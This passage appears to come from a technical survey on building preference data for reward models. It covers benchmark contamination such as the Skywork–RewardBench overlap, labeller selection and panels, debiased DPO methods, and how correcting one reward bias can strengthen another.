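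*RankJudge* (2026) found a much larger effect in a test of the evaluators themselves. It ranks 21 models on how well they compare conversations written by a language model. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it had written the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first both times, although it wrote none of the conversations. Relatedness can therefore still change results for current models, but here it helped the evaluator rather than a student.

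Many developers now avoid preference leakage by choosing evaluators from other model families. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that learn from larger ones, used no evaluators from the teacher's or student's family. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, used Llama 3.1 8B to label stories for training and Yi 1.5 9B to evaluate the resulting rankers. Excluding related evaluators leaves the size of the leakage unknown, because measuring it would also require their scores.

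## Test data that leaks into preference training sets

Using an evaluator from an unrelated model family removes one source of inflated scores, but scores can still be inflated if the test items are in the training data. Reward models are especially exposed to this problem because most of their benchmarks consist of preference pairs, as their training data does, so a developer could add a public benchmark to a training set without reformatting it. Overlap can also arise by accident, as it did in 2024 with prompts that a language model had supposedly generated.

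### The Skywork overlap

In September 2024, Skywork, a research group at the Chinese company Kunlun, released the first version of its preference collection, which had about 82,000 pairs. By October, reward models trained on it held first and seventh place on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 test pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) reports that about a third of the pairs in the collection, 27,785, came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated with Llama 3.1 405B.

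The Magpie method uses a chat model's message template to make the model write its own prompts. Normally the model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and a marker that opens the model's turn. Magpie sends only the first marker, and the model continues with a plausible user message because such messages followed the marker in its training. The model then writes several responses to that message. The reward model ArmoRM scores five of them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring become the chosen and rejected responses. Nobody expected to find test questions among the prompts, because the model generates them itself.

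In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, reported an overlap between MagPie data and RewardBench prompts. He used a script that lists every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words in each prompt and flags any two prompts that share a run. By default, it ignores capitalization, punctuation and single characters. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, or 23% of the benchmark.

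The script also scores each match by counting the shared runs. A shared passage of $L$ words, with $L$ at least 13, contains $L-6$ runs of seven words, $L-7$ runs of eight, and so on down to $L-12$ runs of 13. The total is

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(L-n+1) = 7L-63$$

The strongest match scored 2,128, which corresponds to a single shared passage of 313 words. The third strongest scored 294, or 51 words. Two people would not write the same 51 words by chance. But a match that scores 1 shares only one seven-word run, which may be a stock phrase.

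| Type of test item | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|
| Code, in six programming languages | 297 |
| Mathematics | 233 |
| Requests that a model should refuse | 65 |
| General chat | 42 |
| Instruction-following, from the LLMBar test | 36 |

Mathematics and code account for almost four-fifths of the matches. Each of the six programming languages had between 44 and 53 matches, probably because the benchmark poses the same problems in every language, so about 50 problems are counted six times. Skywork's selection also favoured these subjects, keeping the top 30% of Magpie's pairs on mathematics and on code but only 10% of the rest.

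Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model was reproducing them. The overlap may also have arisen because the benchmark borrowed from training data, since some of the LLMBar prompts in RewardBench came from Alpaca, a popular training set. Meta has not published Llama's training data, so outsiders can't trace each prompt.

### Scores after cleaning

Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra, and released the result as version 0.2. The table counts the overlap that remained and the overlap in two other public datasets used to train many open reward models.

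| Dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the overlapping training prompts, but it removed every match for only 32% of the affected test prompts. One match is enough to expose a test prompt, so the 92% figure overstates how thorough the cleaning was.

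The team then retrained both reward models. If the overlap had inflated their scores, those scores should have fallen, especially in RewardBench's reasoning category, which contains the mathematics and code. The table also includes results from RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly new.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Reasoning category | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 73.1 |
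| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 96.7 | 71.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, version 0.1 | 93.8 | 96.1 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 98.1 | 75.3 |

Scores rose slightly on the benchmark with the overlap and fell slightly on the newer one, the opposite of what contamination would cause. Removing every pair with a match, including those outside Magpie Ultra, gave almost the same RewardBench results. The differences are small and come from single training runs, so it is safest to conclude that the overlap had no visible effect.

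Two other results support this. In the 2024 report, reward models trained on Preference 700K, which overlaps with more of the benchmark, scored only 86.9 and 88.1. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues later trained a reward model on Magpie Ultra alone. It scored 68.1 on RewardBench, the fourth-lowest among the 40 training sets they compared.

The likely reason is that the search found only shared prompts. Llama generated Magpie's responses, and ArmoRM ranked them. A reward model trained on this data might have trained on a test prompt without learning which of the benchmark's two responses was correct. Training on the benchmark's own responses and labels would give it a far greater advantage.

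### What word matching misses

A search for shared runs of words finds copies but not rewritten versions. Suppose a test asks "Which gas do plants absorb from the air during photosynthesis?" and a training prompt asks "During photosynthesis, plants take in what gas from the atmosphere?" The questions are the same, but they share no run longer than two words. Language models can paraphrase like this at almost no cost, so a developer could easily hide copied test items. A model that generates training prompts could also paraphrase test items without anyone intending it.

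Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that searches can also miss multiple-choice questions. If the question is short, most of the long word runs include the answer options, so shuffling the options breaks those runs. Changing "A)" to "a." can also prevent a match in a search that keeps punctuation, but not in Lambert's script, which drops both the letter and the punctuation.

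Requiring a match of at least seven words catches short copies but also flags stock phrases. Requiring at least 13 words causes fewer false alarms, but it misses any prompt shorter than that and any copy in which every thirteenth word has been changed. Lambert's search also compared only the prompts, so it would miss a benchmark response copied under a reworded prompt. No search of the preference data can reveal what the base model learned before preference training.

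### A test for memorised wording

Skywork's second generation of reward models, released in July 2025, led all seven benchmarks its developers used. HelpSteer2, one of the datasets in Skywork's first collection, had Wang as its lead author, and Wang thought the new results were implausibly good. Two of the benchmarks barely correlated with each other, yet the new model did well on both. On JudgeBench, which contains difficult reasoning questions, an 8B reward model that only scored each response did about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, which could reason at length first. Skywork had not released the new training data, so outsiders could not search it for overlap with the benchmarks.

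Wang used JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items for an indirect test. The prompts for these items end with an instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The responses still stated their answers elsewhere, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same.

| Reward model | Original items | Instruction removed | Drop in points |
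|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B, 26 million pairs | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The first model differs from the second only in its extra training on 14 million pairs with reversed labels. These pairs gave it a 5.8-point lead on the original items, but the lead disappeared when the instruction was removed. This weakens the case that the reversed pairs taught it better judgement, at least on questions of this kind.

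The first model lost a net 21 of the 154 items, and the others lost about seven to nine. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference if few items changed in the other direction, but Wang doesn't report how many did.

Wang concludes that the model had overfitted to the JudgeBench template and "possibly (but not definitively)" had an unfair advantage. There are also explanations that don't involve leaked test items. Every model lost points, including the two from 2024, so the edit itself probably made the items harder. A string such as "KKKKK" shows which option a response chose, and without it the reward model must find the answer in the reasoning. The extra pairs may also have included other multiple-choice questions with the same kind of ending, which would teach a model to rely on the string even if the training data contained no JudgeBench items.

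Repeating the test on freshly written questions could show which explanation is right. If removing the instruction lowered the model's score as much as it did on JudgeBench, the model would be relying on the format. If the score fell that much only on the JudgeBench items, the model had probably seen them before.

Wang also suspected the base model, because Llama 3.1 8B scored much higher than the newer Qwen3 8B after training on the same data. But the gaps he gives, 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, match a comparison in which only the Llama model was trained on the extra pairs. With equal training data, the gaps in Liu and colleagues' results are still large, at 10.2 and 6.6 points. However, Gemma 2 9B, trained on the same curated data, scored between the two models on average, so Llama is not a lone outlier.

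A later version of the Skywork report is the closest thing to a reply. It doesn't mention Wang's test, but it describes a filter for shared runs of 13 words, and stricter checks, that the team applied before each round of labelling. The filter would miss paraphrases, for the reasons above.

The later report also uses the reward models to train chat models, a test that Wang had found missing. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the 26-million-pair Llama reward model raised this to 40.9, while the best reward model from 2024 raised it only to 34.4. The newer reward model also agreed with people's choices on 81.2% of an internal set of held-out comparisons, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. It also led RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' results, scoring 84.1, and most of that benchmark's prompts had been unpublished until a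 month before the model's release. The 26-million-pair model therefore seems to be a real improvement. None of these results rules out contamination in the larger version, which showed the big drop.

The 26-million-pair model, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, did much worse in a test on rewritten prompts. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) took prompts from six public benchmarks and rewrote them into more complex variants to reduce contamination. Twenty language models supplied the responses. The team compared ten reward models two at a time, picking the ten response pairs on which the two models' scores differed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response in each pair was better. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork's Gemma 27B model from 2024 came first, with 91.6%.

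These percentages measure how often each reward model agreed with Claude when it disagreed with another reward model. They average 50% across the ten models because only one of the two can agree with Claude in each disagreement. A reward model could therefore do well on typical pairs and still score below 50% here. Luo and colleagues see the result as a sign that fixed benchmarks overrate the model. But the rewriting also made the prompts more complex, and only the same comparison on the original prompts could show whether familiarity with them had helped. The ranking also conflicts with the reinforcement learning results, where the newer reward model did much better than the 2024 one.

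### Labellers that have seen the reference labels

A similar problem can affect the choice of labeller. Developers often compare candidates by how well they match a public set of human preference labels. If one candidate trained on those labels, it can recall some of them instead of judging the responses. Suppose its true agreement rate is $A$ and it recalls the label on a share $m$ of the pairs. If those pairs are typical, its measured rate is

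$$A' = A + m(1-A)$$

If a labeller's true rate is 67% and it recalls the labels for 10% of the pairs, its measured rate is 70.3%. A developer would prefer it to a clean labeller that scores 69%, although the clean one would make fewer errors on new data. Recall on just over 6% of the pairs would be enough to reverse the order. Since current labellers often score within a few points of each other, even slight contamination could change which one the developer chooses. The developer might never notice the mistake, because the new pairs have no human labels to check against.

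Direct evidence would require comparing two labellers that were identical except that only one had trained on the reference labels. Liu and colleagues came fairly close, though they used reward models rather than prompted labellers. They trained the same kind of reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets separately, and on all of them combined. One of their benchmarks, PPE Human Preference, consists of users' votes from Chatbot Arena, and two of the training sets also contain Arena votes.

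| Training data | Arena benchmark | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, 100K set | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| Arena votes, 55K set | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| All datasets combined | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| Best dataset on average (Olmo 2 1B mix) | 63.1 | 69.4 |

The two Arena sets produced the best scores on the Arena benchmark but ranked near the bottom on average. The reward models may have learned what Arena users like, which is legitimate if the developer wants to predict those users' preferences. They may also have benefited from individual comparisons that appear in both the training data and the benchmark. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a developer who chose a labeller by its Arena score would overestimate how well it predicts other people's preferences.

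A labeller's prompt can also contain reference labels, as in the Skywork-V2 pipeline. The team measured agreement on the same gold set that supplied the labelled examples in the prompts. Agreement was 75% on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones for language models alone, and 93% and 84% with the full procedure. Much of this gain may be real, but if a test pair's examples included a near-duplicate, the model could copy its label, and the agreement rate would overstate the model's accuracy on pairs with no close match.

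To detect whether a labeller has seen a benchmark's labels, a developer could ask new people, recruited in the same way as the original annotators, to judge a sample of the benchmark's pairs. A clean labeller should agree with the old and new labels about equally often, while a contaminated one would agree more with the old labels because it has also memorized the original annotators' careless or unusual choices.

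### Defences

New test prompts are the most direct protection. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished messages people had sent to chat models, collected with their consent. Malik and colleagues also checked the benchmark against 20 tests commonly used for chat models and found no overlap. If a reward model benchmark shares prompts with a chat benchmark, the same contamination can raise both scores and make one look like a good predictor of the other.

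Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, but this drop doesn't measure how contaminated the old benchmark was, because the new questions are harder and most items have four responses instead of two. RewardBench 2 uses unseen prompts to guard against contamination, but that protection fades once the benchmark is public.

Choosing benchmarks by release date can reduce contamination from the base model's training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released at most a month before the base model, which leaves little time for the items to enter that data. The same rule would work for choosing a labeller, if candidates are tested on human labels collected after their training ended. It does not protect against test items that enter through preference data assembled later.

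A private test set stays useful longer than a public one, and Wang recommends using one, citing Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard. But outsiders can't check a private set's labels for errors, so they have to trust the maintainers. The maintainers can test open-weight models on their own machines. To test a labeller available only through its developer's servers, they have to send the items to the developer, so the set stays private only if the developer doesn't keep them for training.

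Altering the items in a benchmark that is already public can show whether a model depends on their particular wording. This works best with a control, such as the four sibling models in Wang's test. Without them, the whole 13.6-point drop would have looked like overfitting, even though the edit lowered every model's score by about five points.

The other checks are easier when developers disclose their training data. Lambert could find the 2024 overlap because Skywork had published its training pairs, but the later data was private, so Wang had to rely on an indirect test. After the 2024 case, the RewardBench leaderboard began to flag models known to have trained on the overlapping dataset. Wang warns that this can discourage openness, because developers can avoid the flag by hiding their data. He suggests that leaderboards instead label every model to show whether its data, only its weights,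 or neither has been made public.

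## Choosing, combining and correcting labellers

The labeller that is most accurate on a clean set of human labels may still be a poor choice because of its other roles in the pipeline.

### One choice worked through

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 15,000 preference pairs. Generators A, B and C each wrote a third of the responses, and every pair compares responses from two different generators, so A's text appears in 10,000 pairs. Model A is also the most accurate candidate for labeller. On a test that contains none of A's text, A agrees with people on 72% of pairs, compared with 69% for an unrelated model, D. The developer also plans to use A as the evaluator.

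| Option | Effect on the labels | Effect on the test score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A in all three roles | May favour A's text in 10,000 pairs | May be inflated | None at first |
| Drop the pairs with A's text | No self-preference | May still be inflated by A's labels | Two-thirds of the data |
| Use D as the labeller | About 450 more errors | May still be inflated by A's text | More pairs to make up for the errors |
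| Use another evaluator | None | Removes A's influence as evaluator | Scores no longer comparable with earlier ones |

If A favours its own text by eight percentage points, about 800 labels change in its favour, and labelling more pairs would repeat the bias. Yet A's agreement rate might hardly fall. People split almost evenly between two close responses, so switching such labels to A's response corrects nearly as many as it makes wrong.

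If A's pairs are dropped, 10,000 replacements would cost only 100 to 200 dollars at Banerjee and colleagues' price of one to two cents per pair. Losing A's responses matters more, because they may be the best in the pool.

Using D is also cheap if its extra errors are random. By the earlier formula, an error rate of 28% shrinks a preference to 0.44 of its size, and a rate of 31% shrinks it to 0.38. Making up the difference takes (0.44/0.38)², or 1.34, times as many labels. That is about 5,000 more pairs, which cost 50 to 100 dollars.

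A is not a safe evaluator under any of these options. It still wrote a third of the training text if D does the labelling, and it still supplied the labels if its text is removed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, labelling alone caused some leakage, though less than writing the answers. The developer should therefore change the evaluator whichever labeller it picks, after checking the new evaluator's judgements against people's.

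Choosing between A and D takes two measurements. First, both models label the 10,000 pairs. If A picks its own text 60% of the time and D picks A's text 54% of the time, A may be biased or may be detecting merits that D misses. People then label 500 of the pairs, which costs about 650 dollars at the price given earlier for human labels. If people pick A's text at a rate close to D's, D is the better choice, and if their rate is close to A's, A can be kept.

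Two simpler checks can rule out a candidate before this. The first is to swap the order of the responses and see how often the verdict changes. A labeller that picks its preferred response with probability $p$ in either order will change its verdict on $2p(1-p)$ of pairs, which is never more than half. In the crossed experiment by Awuni and colleagues, Gemma changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have been choosing by position. Qwen changed its verdict on 42.1%, which could be noise. The second check, from Yang and colleagues, uses 100 pairs whose responses differ in quality by at least 2.5 points out of 10. A model that picks the better response in fewer than 80 of them is unfit to judge, even if it seems neutral.

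### Panels and effective votes

Instead of choosing one labeller, a developer can let several vote. If their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel. If each error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the average of $k$ errors has variance $s^2[1+(k-1)r]/k$. That equals the variance for a smaller number of independent labellers:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

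Nine labellers with a correlation of $r = 0.44$ are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.44)$, or about two, independent labellers. Adding more such labellers cannot raise this number above $1/r$, which is about 2.3 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these figures on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, using a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. Kohli also tested the panel on three datasets about whether one statement follows from another or explains it, scoring its answers against the majority answer of 100 people. The last column gives the accuracy expected if the same models made independent errors.

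| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On three of the four datasets, the best single model beat the panel. Picking that model after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance, and a developer needs human labels to identify it. But a developer who has those labels may do better with one well-chosen labeller than with a panel of nine.

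Choosing one model per family didn't help. On MNLI, the seven models chosen this way provided 1.93 effective votes. The three most correlated pairs of models all came from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking models to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely changed the results.

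Panels reduce a bias more when only one member has it. If one of four labellers adds eight points to its own family's win rate, the panel's average rises by only two. Averaging would not reduce a preference for long answers that all four share.

The make-up of a panel can still change many verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced one, which had a labeller from each of the four model families they used. When one member of a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the winners changed. Family preference can't account for all of these changes, because just removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the winners.

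For training data, an alternative to using a panel is to label more pairs. Nine votes on each pair take nine times as many queries as one vote, and random errors already average out over a large dataset. The best reason to use a panel is therefore to dilute leanings that its members don't share, and a small panel can do much of that. In Kohli's data, five models provided 90% as many effective votes as nine.

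### Keeping models away from their own family

A stricter approach is to ban models from judging their own family. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system in which a pool of models writes test questions, answers them and scores the answers. The system can exclude every evaluator from the same developer as the model being scored. This exclusion changed none of the rankings checked and moved scores by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

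The small effect is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because one of the rankings came from science questions with fixed answers. The three evaluators gave identical verdicts on these, so dropping one could not have changed the ranking. The three ranked models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, also differed widely in ability. In three more open-ended subjects, with 40 questions each, Apartsin and Aperstein estimated how much GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers compared with the other evaluators. The estimates were +0.04, −0.04 and −0.04. Effects this small could affect the ranking of closely matched models.

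CoEval tested evaluation, but the same rule can guide labelling. In the worked example, A, the better labeller, could label the 5,000 pairs that contain none of its text, and D could label the other 10,000. But the labelling standard would then depend on whether a pair contains A's text. If D favours long answers more than A does, the classifier learns one standard from pairs with A's text and another from the rest. Having both models label a few hundred pairs from each group would show how much their standards differ.

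CoEval can also give more weight to evaluators that agree with the others, which needs no human labels. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six evaluators that scored at random to four competent ones, the weighted scores tracked the reference as well as before. But when five evaluators shared one systematic error, they outvoted the four competent ones and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein rely on using evaluators from different developers to keep errors independent, but Kohli's results give little reason to expect that independence.

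### Correcting a rate with human labels

A small human-labelled sample can correct an estimate even when every model labeller is biased. Suppose model A picks its own response in 60% of the 10,000 pairs that contain one. People then label a random sample of 500 of those pairs. In this sample, A picks its own response 61% of the time, and people pick A's response 53% of the time. A therefore picks its own response eight points more often than people do, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 pairs is 60 − 8, or 52%.

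The sampling error depends on how often A and people disagree on individual pairs. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the 95% margin is nearly five points either way. That is small enough to show that A favours its own text, but the excess could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points. The margin is also slightly wider than the 4.4 points for the people's 53% alone. If A and people disagreed on only 10% of pairs, the margin would fall to about 2.8 points.

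The correction in this example breaks even at about 75% agreement, the top of the usual range for labellers on chat responses. Applying only part of the correction avoids a loss below that level, but at 70% agreement the 10,000 machine labels are then worth only about 90 extra human ones. Kohli also cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the evaluator is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

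A corrected rate also doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so it can't repair a training set by itself.

### Debiased training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the training loss. Their first method, debiased DPO, takes $N$ pairs with machine labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs that both people and the labeller have judged. It minimises

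$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair, $\hat z$ the labeller's choice and $z$ the human one. The first part is ordinary DPO on the machine labels. The second estimates how much the labeller's errors distort that loss and subtracts the distortion. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the same generators wrote both sets of pairs. Otherwise it gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the machine-labelled ones.

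The bracket is zero when the labeller and the person agree, and otherwise its size equals the gap between the two DPO scores. In the tides example the gap is 0.8, so the bracket is −0.8 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and the person chose the other. Subtracting it pushes the model towards the person's choice.

Unlike in ordinary DPO, that push does not weaken as the model comes to agree with the human label. A flexible model could therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the gap in scores on a few disputed pairs. The theory rules this out by assuming that scores are bounded. In practice, developers would have to rely on short training runs or some other limit.

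Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right]\right)$$

Here $v$ measures how flexible the model is, $\nu$ is the rate at which the labeller and people disagree, $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on certain probabilities and weights, and the last term is the error in estimating the weights. Halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed to keep the second term the same. The proof assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the chat model can represent them, and that no relevant response is vanishingly rare.

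The companion method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It aims directly at the probability that people would prefer the trained model's response to the reference copy's, and repeats four steps:

1. The model in training writes one response to each prompt, and the reference copy writes two.
2. The labeller estimates the probability that the new response beats each of the other two, and the method averages these estimates.
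3. On the human-labelled pairs, the method calculates the average difference between the labeller's and people's choices. It gives more weight to pairs that the current model and the reference copy would be likely to write.
4. It subtracts this difference from the labeller's estimate and updates the model to raise the result, with a penalty for drifting from the reference copy.

Errors in the labeller's probabilities and errors in the model of how the human-labelled responses arose enter DIPO's main bound only as a product, which is small if either kind of error is small. With many more machine labels than human ones, DIPO also estimates the preference probability as precisely as any standard method can. But that result assumes the labeller's error shrinks towards zero as the data grows, and error from a persistent family preference would not.

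The weights are a practical weakness because they compare the probabilities of whole responses, so small per-token differences multiply. If one model gives each token a probability 5% higher than another does, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 17,000. Capping the weights, as Xia and colleagues do for DIPO, keeps training stable but can bring some bias back.

In their main experiments, they took datasets with reference labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a labeller, and restored the correct labels on a random 20% of pairs. The table shows win rates for debiased DPO. For sentiment, the opponent is the model before preference training, and for the other tasks it is a reference response. The last row uses labels from Qwen3 1.7B instead of random flips, and labels from Qwen3 30B in place of human labels.

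| Task | Before training | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak labeller | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO closed 77–92% of the gap between mixed and fully correct labels when the errors were random, but only 60% when they came from the weak labeller. The two labellers in the weak-labeller test agreed on 62% of pairs, so the error rate was about the same as with random flips. The difference suggests that a real labeller's errors are harder to correct than random ones, although the two dialogue tests also used different response pairs and evaluators.

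DIPO improved on its uncorrected version too, raising the win rate on summaries from 66.2% to 71.7%, but an existing method that trains on fixed pairs without debiasing reached 73.1%. Giving the human labels extra weight in DIPO raised its rate to 77.6%.

The main comparisons leave out a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels, so readers cannot tell how much the machine labels contributed. Weighting human labels more heavily brought a further gain, which suggests that the human labels accounted for much of the improvement. None of the tests included a labeller that favoured its own model family. In the weak-labeller test, the model that stood in for people also evaluated the results and came from the same family as the labeller.

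### Changing what the labeller sees

Other remedies change the responses or the question and need no human labels. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to stop labellers from recognising their own text. Each labeller answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave reasons. A separate model then replaced two words in the labeller's answer with synonyms, and the labeller judged the altered answer against another model's. The table shows the results for four of the nine labellers.

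| Labeller | Correct when its own answer was wrong | After replacing two words | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1 |

The gain in the second column is partly automatic, because anything that makes a labeller choose its own answer less often helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. Overall accuracy is the fairer measure. It rose for six of the nine labellers and fell for three, with the largest drop (2.8 points) for DeepSeek-V3. Human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, and the same changes to other models' text affected labellers' choices less. The edits therefore seem to have slightly weakened a real preference that labellers have for their own answers.

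A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. When the labeller paraphrased the competing answer, so that both were in its own style, it chose its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once style no longer differs, the labeller picks the answer it agrees with. Rewriting cannot fix that, and for questions with a right answer, a labeller that can answer them correctly would help more.

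A developer who alters responses for labelling can still put the original text in the training set, so synonym replacement requires little more than an extra query per response.

Yang and colleagues changed the prompt instead. Their labellers first rated each response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. With the new prompt, they compared the two responses on each of the five criteria, and the response that won on most of them was preferred. This reduced the size of the bias by 31.5% on average among models with a marked bias in either direction. However, the experiment changed two things at once, because the labellers also went from rating single responses to comparing pairs. The new prompt may also be worse for training, since the AIR experiments got better chat models from labellers that rated one response at a time.

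### Sending some pairs to people

Because human labels are expensive, developers need to use them where they make the most difference. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a router that decides whether a person or a language model should label each pair. Reward models trained on the resulting mixture scored 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only model labels. When the reward models were used to pick the best of several responses, the gain was 2–3%. By contrast, Banerjee and colleagues and Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from mixing labels without choosing which pairs each source labelled.

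Miranda and colleagues found that prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns gained the most from human labels. This casts doubt on sending the hardest pairs to human labellers. When two responses are nearly equal, people disagree too, and one person's vote adds little information. It may be better to discard such pairs, as in the confidence filtering described earlier, than to pay people to label them.

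Disagreement among labellers is an obvious way to choose which items to send to people. In Kohli's MNLI data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Sending every disputed item to people would therefore have covered about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but people would have had to label two-thirds of the data. It would also have missed the 29 items on which the models were unanimous but wrong. Such shared errors are the most likely to follow a pattern, so people should also check a random sample of the undisputed pairs.

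### When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make the trained model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a Skywork-V2 reward model. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token to discourage long answers. They trained four models at each of three penalty levels, and the table compares no penalty with the highest penalty.

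| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The mechanism is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model dropped its hedging to save words and that the reward model scored the unhedged answers as confident. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts.

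One bias can limit the effect of another. As a simplified example, suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.4 per unit of length and 0.3 per unit of confidence. In the starting model's responses, both features have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging. If the features are normally distributed and the drift penalty has a weight of 1, training raises average confidence by 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. Without the length bonus, confidence rises by 0.3, because training no longer favours longer, more hedged answers.

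The effect of a correction depends on how features are related in the model being trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always separate a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. The same corrected reward model can help one chat model and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none was published with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

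They recommend testing a correction by using the reward model either to pick the best of several responses or in a short training run, with at least two starting models from different lines. The test should track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. It can detect a shift only in the features it measures.

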